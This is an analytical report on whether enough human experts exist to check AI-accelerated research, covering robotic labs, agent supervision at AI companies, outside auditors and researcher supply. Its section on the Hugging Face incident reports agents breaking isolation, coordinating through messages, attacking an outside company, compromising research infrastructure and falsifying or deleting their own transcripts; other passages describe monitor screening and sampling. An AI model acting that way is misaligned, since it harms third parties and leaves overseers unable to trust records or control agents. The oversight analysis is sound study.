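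Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and several colleagues re-examined A-Lab's X-ray diffraction patterns and concluded in 2024 that it had discovered no new materials. In many cases the software had matched the peaks badly. The computer predictions used to choose the targets also gave each element its own place in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share places. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds.

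Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but maintained that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He has a case on that narrower point, because the robots did make dozens of samples with little help. But the dispute was about what the samples were, and making them faster would not have helped to identify them correctly.

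If a crystallographer takes one working day to analyse a pattern and compare it with known compounds, checking 41 claims takes 41 working days. Seventeen days of robot time contain about 12 working days, so such a laboratory would need between three and four crystallographers to keep up. The one-day figure is an assumption, but even at two hours a pattern, a single crystallographer would spend most of the week on this work.

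### What automated laboratories leave to people

Robots relieve people of weighing, mixing, heating and measuring. They can work through the night, repeat a procedure the same way each time and record every step. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at Google DeepMind, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what agents ran overnight and adjusting their direction.

Someone still has to choose the experiments. An automated laboratory can quickly search the options its owners have defined, but a robot that heats powders can't test whether a compound made in solution would have been better. Someone also has to recognise artefacts, which are results produced by the equipment or the method instead of by nature. A dirty furnace can yield the same false signal in every sample, and repeating the run will only make the signal look more reliable. Someone who has worked with furnaces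 is most likely to suspect the furnace. Google DeepMind calls this practical craft tacit knowledge and says AI models lack it, although scientists can now write some of it down as instructions for agents.

An automated laboratory is most likely to run short of people who can interpret its results. For example, a specialist who has 20 hours a week and needs two hours to interpret each sample can keep up with a laboratory that makes 10 samples a week by hand. If robots raise production to 50, the specialist can still interpret only 10, and the other 40 either wait or go out unchecked. If 40 of the 50 are clear cases, software could interpret those and leave 10 for the specialist, provided it can tell which cases are clear.

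Much of biology is different because the experiments are slow. Google DeepMind concedes that automated laboratories suit only some fields and remain expensive. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated facilities. Funding on that scale could create a shortage of specialists within weeks in materials chemistry, where a furnace can run day and night. When a biologist's cells take a month to grow, the same money would buy more experiments in parallel, but the biologist would still have a month during each one to interpret the previous results.

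## Field evidence from AI companies and their outside auditors

AI companies run the largest known concentrations of research agents. Their experiments run on computers, so agents don't have to wait for a laboratory. The research often produces a more capable agent, so an uncaught error can carry over into the systems that do the next round of work. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on the share of their research that agents now do and how much human attention those agents get.

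### Claude "leads" a quarter of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its computing power goes. The first measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

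Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

The 26 per cent figure is rough. Anthropic based it on Slack messages and other internal records, which miss whatever nobody wrote down, and its own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

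The scale also depends on what counts as supervision. The main difference between AL4 and AL5 is that at AL4 a person sets the task and watches over it. If that person's approval is only a formality, the records may still list the task as supervised. Some of the 26 per cent could therefore be autonomous in practice, and the index would not reliably identify these cases.

### OpenAI's research intern

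OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met this goal. The term means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, which fits that account.

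The agents still need human help. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Of those that agents had completed successfully in the previous six months, over half had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

This finding leaves fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, quite uncertain. Suppose an agent spends three hours on such a task and half the tasks need one ten-minute intervention. A supervisor could then handle about 37 agents, or about 8 if the tasks that need help need it five times each. Neither figure allows for failed tasks or checking the finished work.

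Agents have also taken over some of the help that researchers used to give one another. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. The company could use the freed expert time for checking, but the team that ended its office hours now uses it to improve other systems.

### Thirty thousand agents and 5,300 employees

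In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At six agents per person, 5,000 people would have to be on duty at all times to attend to them. Keeping that many on duty all year, including nights, weekends and holidays, would take about 27,400 employees if each works 1,600 hours a year.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites the company's share prospectus for a headcount of 5,300 on 30 September, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. This includes non-technical staff. If all 5,300 did nothing but supervise agents, an average of about 970 would be on duty at any moment, with 31 agents each. If only technical staff supervised, and assuming they make up half the workforce, each would have 62 agents. If each agent needed ten minutes of attention, a supervisor would have to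 be able to leave each one alone for about ten hours at a time.

Jarred Sumner had about 64 agents running at the peak of the Bun port. He had a very large test suite to catch their mistakes, but most research has nothing comparable.

The figure of 30,000 agents may overstate the problem, because many of them could be subagents that report to another agent. If each agent that a person deals with directs nine others, only 3,000 need human supervision. At six agents per person, that still takes about 2,700 employees, or half the workforce.

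In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 hours of agent time for every hour of human work, a tenth of the 31 hours calculated for Anthropic. The companies may count agents differently, and OpenAI's figure covers only its research organisation. Some people also have much more to supervise than the average. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the company's public prices, while the heaviest tenth of users exceeded $7,000.

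Anthropic's code reviewers face the same strain. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing a colleague's code in 2024 would now need 45 hours a day to review it the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the constraint inside the company, and Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

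### What people see after the monitors

Anthropic can run so many agents because people don't watch most of them. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports more than a billion decisions in August, of which the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions in the month, or nearly 700 a day.

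A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of the most serious go to people. Since the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, it must examine 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see roughly one transcript in every one to two million.

The table estimates the labour other arrangements would take, assuming a person needs ten minutes to read a flagged transcript and four hours to investigate an escalated case.

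| What people check | Hours a week | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 escalated cases | 200 | 7 |
| 299 flagged transcripts, chosen at random | 50 | 2 |
| 26,000 flagged transcripts, chosen at random | 4,300 | 140 |
| All 100,000 flagged transcripts | 16,700 | 540 |
| All 30,000 agents, six per supervisor | 840,000 | 27,400 |

Seven people could investigate the cases that reach them now. The automated review selects those cases, and people can check whether it selects the right ones by reading a sample of the transcripts it set aside. If 1 per cent of the flagged transcripts, or 1,000 a week, were serious cases that the review had wrongly dismissed, a random sample of 299 would very probably include one. If the review missed only ten a week, people would have to read about 26,000 transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

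Reading flagged transcripts can't reveal misbehaviour that the monitors missed. To estimate how often the monitors miss it, testers could stage misbehaviour and count how many cases the monitors catch. If the monitors caught all of 299 staged cases, Anthropic could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 1 per cent of cases like those. It would learn much less about kinds of misbehaviour that the testers hadn't thought of.

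### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the attack.

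Agents had been leaving notes for one another during training runs since May. OpenAI took the affected service offline and rebuilt it in early July, presumably because somebody had noticed part of the problem. The agents started again on 8 July, and more than 50 had joined within hours. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Hugging Face had already disclosed publicly on 16 July, four days before the shutdown, that it had been attacked, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

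A staff shortage is unlikely to explain the delay. After the attack, a person who read the records of four of the 1,200 agents, chosen at random, would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 700 that took part. If there had been 30,000 agents instead, reading 127 records would have given a 95 per cent chance and taken one person about three working days, at ten minutes per record. These figures assume that the records were accurate, which is doubtful. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents had worked out how to falsify or delete their own transcripts. Anyone checking the records therefore needs a copy that agents can't change.

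People might also have prevented the incident by checking the tasks before assigning them. TechCentral.ie quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress as saying that researchers essentially triggered it by assigning about 200 impossible tasks. Checking those tasks in advance would have taken 400 hours, at two hours per task, whereas reading the 70,000 messages and files afterwards would take more than 2,300 hours, at two minutes per item. But it can be hard to tell that a security problem has no solution, so two hours may often not be enough.

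OpenAI has promised to escalate alerts faster and to pause some activity when staff can't quickly resolve them. But judging by its own figures, a pause may not reduce reviewers' workload much. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, and the increase there offset about 85 per cent of the drop. If those models need as much monitoring as Astra, the total workload hardly changed.

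### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

The outside investigation shows how few people do this kind of work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI. If each worked eight hours a day, they had about seven seconds for each message or file.

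Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that to get through the material, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They found agents unreliable at this kind of investigation but considered manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available. They didn't notice the model lying but weren't confident they would have.

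Reading all the messages and files was infeasible in six days, but about 18 people could have done it in a month at two minutes per item. The agents' full transcripts would have added a great deal of work. A model from another company might have been a safer assistant because it had no part in the incident, though OpenAI might reasonably object to sending its internal records to a competitor's system.

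Eighteen person-days per investigation is a useful minimum for planning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Investigating all 44 at that rate would take about four person-years. METR wants deep investigations of only the most serious incidents, so the existing cases are manageable. But Anthropic's monitors alone pass 50 cases a week to people, or 2,600 a year. Outside investigation of all of them would take 234 person-years, while investigating one in a hundred would take a little over two.

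### Embedded evaluators and public bodies

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the number of agents. A team of 20 would have 1,500 agents per member, too many to supervise directly, but it could choose the random samples, run the staged tests and check that the records are complete.

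The evaluators would have to be on site all the time, or at least visit often. The share of work led by Claude rose from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, so an auditor who visited every February would not have reported the change until a year after the previous visit.

Governments employ evaluators too, notably at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. If each had 150 technical staff working normal hours, about 55 of the 300 would be on duty at any moment. At six agents each, they could supervise 330, about 1 per cent of Anthropic's total. Like the embedded evaluators, government evaluators can test models and inspect a company's controls, but they can't take over the day-to-day supervision.

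Adding up the staff of every outside body would also exaggerate the supply, because these bodies share some people. The Decoder notes that METR works with the UK institute, gives technical support to the EU AI Office and runs pilot projects with five AI companies. A METR researcher who is busy at Anthropic for the autumn can't help a regulator at the same time.

### Auditors required by law

Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405 would increase demand for private auditors. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists SB 315 among the transparency laws the company supported. He now wants binding regulation like that for cars, aircraft and drugs.

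The number of auditors such laws require depends on how much each audit covers. The next table assumes eight companies and 40 working weeks a year.

| Type of audit | Assumed team for each company | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the company followed its written procedures | 2 people for 4 weeks a year | 2 |
| Test whether the procedures work | 10 people for 11 weeks, twice a year | 44 |
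| Permanent presence | 20 people all year | 160 |

For its recent review of Anthropic, METR received internal data from the company over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Even 160 is small compared with Anthropic's 5,300 staff. The two auditors in the first row could probably come from an ordinary compliance firm, but they might approve a monitor that runs exactly as its manual describes and still misses most of what matters. Spotting this failure takes people who understand how agents are trained and how they fail, and most places to learn this are inside the companies that need auditing.

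### Where auditors would come from

Some auditors could come from nonprofits such as METR, whose staff split off from another AI safety organisation in 2023, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Others could be former employees of AI companies. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" as he left Anthropic. People like him know the systems and have shown that they will speak up, but a company could fairly question their impartiality.

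Recruiting is harder for regulators and charities because they can't offer anything close to the equity held by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's outstanding share options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June, after subtracting the cost of exercising them. That averages $18.5 million per current employee, though the typical employee may have far less, since early staff probably hold a large part and some holders may have left.

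The same shares create a conflict of interest. According to IBTimes UK, some current and former staff will be able to transfer 10 per cent of their holdings when trading starts and another 35 per cent after the annual results. An engineer who left to become an auditor could still have most of their wealth in shares of the company they were inspecting.

Hiring from a rival company avoids that problem but puts trade secrets at risk. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on its pace of development because it didn't want to show others how to go faster. It would presumably be even more reluctant to show the details to someone who came from OpenAI and might go back. A waiting period between jobs would help but would require more auditors. If auditors had to spend one idle year for every three years of auditing, keeping 160 at work would take about 213.

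### Whether they can be independent

METR depends on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access to models and free use of them. For METR's independence, the access matters more than the money. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic invited it to review the company's data, but either could decline next time. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions it.

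METR's record so far is reassuring. Its Hugging Face investigation plainly embarrassed OpenAI. Its November report on Anthropic is a weaker test of its independence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate was awkward for Anthropic's chief executive, who had just called for a slowdown, but it might also have pleased investors shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

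The redactions make that report less useful to outsiders. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who says that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions but accepts that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. Chan and Huamani add that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main point, much as METR had to trust some of the company's data. A second team with the same access could check both the judgement and the data, but so few people are qualified that it would probably have to take them from another audit.

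Auditors can use AI to do more work with the people they have, especially when rerunning a company's analysis. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. The success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. An agent could similarly reproduce the 26 per cent figure from the records behind it. That would catch errors in the calculation, but if the agent ran on Claude, it might well repeat Claude's errors in rating the work.

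An auditor also needs the power to stop something. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the prospectus commits the company to embedded evaluators but not to slowing down unilaterally, and presents self-improving AI as necessary to keep up with rivals. These evaluators could report that nobody was properly checking the agents' work, but Anthropic would still decide whether to run fewer agents.

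## Statistics and surveys on the supply of trained researchers

Auditors, referees and code reviewers come from a much larger population of trained people. In 2023 the world had 1,486 researchers per million people, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, or about 12 million in a population of 8.1 billion. Their number has grown by 4.4 per cent a year since 2015, fast enough to double every 16 years.

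The world seems to have plenty of researchers to review the articles it publishes now. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*, a US government report, puts the world's output at 3.5 million science and engineering articles in 2024. If each article needed two reviewers for 20 hours each, and each expert gave 160 hours a year, as in the worked case for the staffing formula, journals would need 875,000 experts, or about 7 per cent of all researchers. If the number of articles doubled every year, however, journals would need every researcher in the world within about four years.

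### Who counts as a researcher

The total of 12 million is in full-time equivalents, which Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2025) defines as the share of normal working hours that someone spends on research and development. A lecturer who spends 40 per cent of the week on research counts as 0.4 of a researcher. So more than 12 million people do research, but many have only part of their week for it.

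The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, also defines researchers broadly, to include managers and engineers who design or oversee research projects in any sector. Businesses carry out 77 per cent of US research and development, and two thirds of the national total is experimental development, which mostly means improving products and processes. A company's battery engineer may be very good at spotting a bad battery experiment, but the company has little reason to give that engineer time to review papers for a journal.

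Europe and Northern America have 41.0 per cent of the world's researchers, and Eastern and South-Eastern Asia have 41.2 per cent, roughly 5 million each. The Asian total is growing about twice as fast (5.7 per cent a year, compared with 2.9). Sub-Saharan Africa has 88 researchers per million people, so a specialist in a crop disease found only there may have very few colleagues nearby who can check their work.

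Comparisons of researcher numbers between countries are easy to get wrong because some figures include technicians and support staff. Researchers make up 42 per cent of research staff in China, compared with an average of 68 per cent across OECD and EU countries. New doctorates are easier to compare. Chinese universities awarded about 53,000 in science and engineering in 2022, and American universities awarded about 45,000 in 2023.

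### New doctorates by field

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate in the country. Its *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* counts 58,131 recipients in the academic year that ended in June 2024, and its *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate* shows that 45,929 of them were in science and engineering.

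| Field | 2004 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 5,776 | 11,169 | +93% |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 6,185 | 9,700 | +57% |
| Physical sciences | 3,337 | 5,401 | +62% |
| Social sciences | 3,879 | 5,285 | +36% |
| Psychology | 3,327 | 4,083 | +23% |
| Computer and information sciences | 948 | 2,982 | +215% |
| Health sciences | 1,419 | 2,509 | +77% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 1,076 | 2,093 | +95% |
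| Agricultural sciences | 1,209 | 1,478 | +22% |
| Earth, atmospheric and ocean sciences | 686 | 1,229 | +79% |

Computer science grew fastest, but doctorates there took 20 years to triple, while submissions to ICML, the machine-learning conference, nearly quadrupled in three.

Trends in narrower categories are harder to interpret because NCSES changed its field codes in 2021. Doctorates listed simply as "mathematics" fell from 635 in 2014 to 227 in 2024, while those in "other" mathematics and statistics rose from 356 to 913. Most of the fall is probably relabelling rather than a loss of people who could referee AI's proofs, since the two categories together grew by 15 per cent.

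### From doctorates to reviewing hours

The number of people a specialty can call on is much smaller than its number of doctorates. NCSES's counts for every fifth year imply that US universities awarded about 16,700 doctorates in materials and mining engineering in the two decades to 2024. Suppose a journal needs people who can tell whether an X-ray pattern shows a new compound. The shares in the table are assumptions, except for the one in the second row, which follows from the doctorate counts.

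| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in the past 20 years | | 16,700 |
| At least five years' experience since | 69% | 11,500 |
| Still doing research in the US | half | 5,700 |
| Expert in this kind of analysis | 1 in 20 | 290 |

If each of the 290 experts can spare 160 hours a year, together they supply about 46,000 hours, equal to the full-time work of 29 people. A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in the dispute over new materials, claimed 41 compounds in 17 days. At that pace, a laboratory would make about 880 claims a year. If each claim took one working day to referee, the 290 experts could review the claims of about six such laboratories, if they refereed nothing else.

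The true number is probably higher, since chemists and physicists also learn to read these patterns and a journal can ask experts abroad. But the example shows why experts' spare hours matter as much as training places. If employers gave each expert a second half-day a week for checking, capacity would double at once. On the same assumptions, doubling the number of experts would take another 16,700 doctorates.

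The specialty requirement removes the largest share of people, and in practice it is the easiest to ignore. An essay on Boston University's website describes a biostatistician, the lead statistician on more than thirty cardiology studies, who used AI to build a program that extracts statistics from published papers. The author found wrong statistics and missing results by reading the output and code, but couldn't properly review the software engineering. A staffing table would have listed the team as experts, but its computational biologists couldn't properly review the engineering either. They had little background in developing Python software, so they only spot-checked the output.

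### Signs of a shortage

Economists usually say that an occupation has a shortage when employers want to hire more people at the current pay than they can find. Pay should then rise faster than in comparable jobs, vacancies should stay open longer and customers should wait longer. A need that nobody will pay for doesn't make pay rise faster or vacancies stay open longer.

In 2024, US workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) had median earnings of $80,000, compared with $60,000 for other workers, and their unemployment rate was lower. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because a steady gap may simply reflect longer training. The STEM group is also too broad to be a good guide to research, since it covers 37 million people, or 26 per cent of the US workforce.

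The job market for new doctorates, however, suggests that employers are not desperate for researchers. Between 2023 and 2024, the share who had a definite job by the time they finished fell in every broad field of science and engineering. It fell by 6 percentage points in the physical sciences and in mathematics and statistics, and by 5 in biology. In most fields, more of the jobs they did have, as a share, were postdocs, which are temporary research posts. The share going to industry has been falling since at least 2022, too early for research agents to be the main cause.

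There are still signs of a shortage of reviewers. In the data Achim cites, the share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell by about half between 2018 and 2024, and First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find 30 mathematicians. Journals seldom pay referees, so they can't attract more of them by raising pay. A field can therefore have people with doctorates looking for work while its papers wait for review.

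Money need not be the obstacle to reviewing every article. Two 20-hour reviews of each of the 3.5 million articles would cost $7 billion a year at $50 an hour, the hourly pay of someone who earns $80,000 for 1,600 hours of work. The United States spent about $1 trillion on research and development in 2024, which was 29 per cent of the world total, so the reviews would cost about 0.2 per cent of world spending. Specialists would probably charge more, but even at four times the rate, the cost would be less than 1 per cent. The hours would still have to come out of their other work.

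AI companies pay specialists to judge their models' answers, and those rates could be one of the best signs of a shortage of checking. A single high rate is weak evidence, because contract pay has to make up for missing benefits and job security. But if the rate for chemists kept rising relative to their salaries, that would be good evidence that checking had become scarce. The work also competes with peer review for scientists' time. At an assumed $100 an hour, a scientist who spent 200 hours a year grading answers would earn $20,000, but would usually earn nothing for spending the same time refereeing.

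### The shortfall forecast in the 1980s

In the late 1980s, analysts at the US National Science Foundation projected that the country would be short of several hundred thousand scientists and engineers within about two decades. They based the projection on a decline in the number of college-age Americans. They counted any drop in degrees below the recent number as a shortfall and didn't estimate how many graduates employers would want to hire.

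The forecast shortfall didn't occur, and many new doctorates struggled to find permanent research posts in the early 1990s. Congress held a hearing on how the forecast had been made. American universities awarded about as many doctorates in science and engineering in 2004 (27,842) as in 1994 (27,331), and the number then rose by 65 per cent over the next 20 years.

Suppose universities used to award 1,000 degrees a year in a field and will soon award 800. The analysts' method gives a shortfall of 200 graduates a year. But if employers want only 700 a year, there will be 100 too many.

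The staffing formula could lead to a similar mistake, because it estimates how many experts a field would need under a given standard of checking, not how many posts will be funded. Universities that expanded doctoral training to match the estimate could train more experts than there are jobs for. The delay adds to this risk, because students who enrol when experts are scarce graduate about six years later, when AI may do more of the checking or demand may have moved to another specialty. Short courses for people who already have doctorates would be less risky.

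### Fewer new doctoral students

The supply of future experts in the United States started to shrink in 2025, when the number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9 per cent from 2024, according to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). Total doctoral enrolment still rose by 0.9 per cent, because the larger classes of earlier years hadn't yet graduated. MATR's *As Universities Cut Back Research New Ph.D. Enrollment in the Sciences Dropped* (2026) reports that most of the drop was in students from abroad, but that fewer Americans started too.

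The decline continued in 2026, when the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities, found that autumn doctoral admissions were down by 15 per cent across 55 of its members. If new enrolment fell by the same share nationally, it would be about 23 per cent below its 2024 level. This is only a rough estimate, because admissions aren't enrolments and these universities aren't typical.

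The figures for the association's public universities in *U of A reports 1% increase in Ph.D. admissions amid nationwide decline* help to explain the drop:

| Public universities in the association | Applications | Admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic students | +2% | −13% |
| International students | −20% | −17% |

More Americans applied but fewer got in, so a lack of places, rather than a lack of interest, limited their numbers. Many universities hesitate to promise a student several years of funding while federal budgets are uncertain. The California Institute of Technology planned to admit 40 per cent fewer new graduate students for this reason, according to ABC Color's *Universidades de EE.UU. registran merma del 15 % en admisiones* (2026). The University of Arizona chose to protect its places, and its admissions rose by 1 per cent.

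Government research budgets fell by more than 5 per cent in real terms in 2025 across the nine countries that had reported by March, and by 7.9 per cent in the United States, according to the OECD (2026). Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* reports that American universities froze hiring and laid off staff in response to cancelled and delayed grants, though courts and settlements restored some of the money.

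These cuts will barely change the number of experts for some years. A student who would have started a six-year doctorate in 2026 would have graduated in 2032 and, by the materials example's standard of five years' experience, become an expert in 2037. In the meantime, a professor with one fewer student might save two hours a week and spend them refereeing. But doctoral students also teach undergraduates, so the professor could just as easily lose those hours to extra teaching.

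### Visas

Students on temporary visas earned 38 per cent of US doctorates in science and engineering in 2024. Their share was higher in computer science (61 per cent), engineering (54 per cent) and mathematics and statistics (about half), fields that supply many of the people who can check code and proofs. If a fifth of these students stopped coming and nobody took their places, computer science would eventually lose 12 per cent of its doctorates, compared with 8 per cent for science and engineering as a whole.

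US officials issued 20 per cent fewer student visas for the spring term of 2026 than a year earlier, according to State Department data cited in Vedomosti's *Что значит уменьшение количества новых аспирантов в США на 15%* (2026). Those visas cover every subject and level. Among full-time students on temporary visas in science, engineering and health, the number of master's students fell by 26 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the number of doctoral students rose by 2 per cent.

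The National Science Board reports that about two thirds of foreign students who earn science and engineering doctorates in the United States are still there ten years later. For every 100 students who would have earned these doctorates but don't come, the country can expect to have about 67 fewer doctorate holders a decade after graduation. The world may lose far fewer, because some will train elsewhere. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of international students in all subjects fell by 3 per cent in the United States but rose by 85 per cent in Canada, 72 per cent in the United Kingdom and 63 per cent in Germany. An American regulator that has to hire citizens or residents would be affected much more than a journal, which can just as easily use reviewers in other countries.

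### Experienced scientists leaving government

The US government is losing trained experts. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*, which relays an analysis by *Science*, reports that more than 10,000 people with doctorates in STEM or health fields left federal jobs in 2025, or 14 per cent of federal employees with such doctorates. At 14 research-heavy agencies, 11 employees with these doctorates left for every one hired. The National Science Foundation had a net loss of 40 per cent of its staff with these doctorates.

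Most of those who left government retired or resigned, and some were academics whose temporary posts had ended. Many could still referee papers, but they can't approve a drug or award a grant on an agency's behalf. The government can therefore lose its capacity for sign-off while the country keeps much of its expertise.

The job market may not absorb everyone who wants to stay in research. *The U.S. lost 20,000 scientific research jobs last year* (Gresser, 2026) gives the loss for 2025. Budget cuts that eliminate jobs reduce the number of working experts, but they also leave trained people available if someone decides to pay them to check AI-accelerated work.

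### Jobs for young workers

Laboratories and companies can also stop hiring beginners because AI does beginners' work, which is the theory behind the missing junior loop. The best-known evidence comes from jobs outside research. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

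Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work may explain the gap. This is plausible because many of the jobs that AI can do on a screen can also be done from home, and beginners learn less from colleagues who don't work alongside them. Researchers could separate the causes by looking at AI-exposed jobs that people still do on site. If young workers lost ground there too, remote work would be a poor explanation.

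Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates, which doesn't contradict the 19 per cent gap. Suppose 100 graduates would once have become programmers, and only 81 now do. If the other 19 find work in shops or go back to university, unemployment doesn't change, but the profession trains 19 fewer people. The supply of experts depends on whether graduates get jobs in which they learn to check work, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

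None of the three findings transfers easily to scientists. Most people finish a doctorate at around 30, so a study of workers aged 22 to 25 includes almost none of them. It is more relevant to the jobs people often hold before starting a doctorate or joining a company's research team, such as research assistant, junior programmer and data analyst. Remote work is unlikely to explain much in laboratories where people handle cells or furnaces, but it could matter in computational research. Doctoral students have funded places rather than ordinary jobs, so their number depends more on grants and visas than on whether AI can do their tasks. The falls in 2025 and 2026 fit that pattern.

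### Surveys of researchers

Headcounts don't show how many researchers can check AI's work, and surveys give only indirect evidence. The survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech reports how much time the scientists spent checking AI output, but that time doesn't show whether the checking found any errors. Two of the survey's three sponsors belong to a company that sells AI.

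Asking researchers whether they have had training in AI, or feel confident checking its work, wouldn't show whether there are enough trained people either. A one-hour talk on writing prompts and a month of finding faults in AI-written analyses could both count as training. Confidence can also be badly wrong. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

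A more useful survey would include a short test. Suppose 1,000 researchers in one specialty each read an AI-written analysis with a planted error, and 600 say they are confident in their checking. If 300 of those 600 and 100 of the other 400 find the error, a planner who relied on confidence would count 600 capable checkers instead of 400. A low response rate could make the estimate worse. If only 1,000 of 5,000 invited researchers replied, they might well be those most interested in AI, and their results would be a poor guide to the other 4,000.

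## Studies of whether people who train with AI acquire judgement

Researchers learn to tell sound results from faulty ones partly by producing results. Someone who has cleaned fifty datasets by hand can recognise a mislabelled column. If AI does the cleaning, students may produce better work during their training but be worse at checking other people's work afterwards. A 2026 comment in *Nature* on AI scientists raises the question of how the "responsible scientist" would acquire the necessary expertise.

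The worry that people who train with AI won't acquire judgement assumes that people need practice at a task to check it well, and that students who use AI lose some of this practice and don't make up for it elsewhere. But a student who saves a month of data cleaning might learn more by spending that month going through flawed analyses with an experienced colleague. Experiments can test the overall effect by comparing what people can do unaided after learning with and without AI.

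### Performance with AI and after it

People usually perform better while AI is helping them, but that shows little about what they have learned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) therefore separates two measures. The tool-removal cost is the difference between people's performance with AI and without it at about the same time. The epistemic transfer effect is the difference between people who practised with AI and people who practised some other way, when both groups are tested later on new material without AI.

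Suppose students who practised with AI find 80 per cent of planted errors with its help and 50 per cent without it, while students who practised alone find 60 per cent without it. Removing the AI lowers the first group's score by 30 percentage points. The transfer effect, which is the difference between the two groups' scores without AI, is minus 10 points. Only the transfer effect measures how practising with AI affected students' skill compared with practising alone. It doesn't show that anyone got worse, because both groups may have started at 40 per cent and improved.

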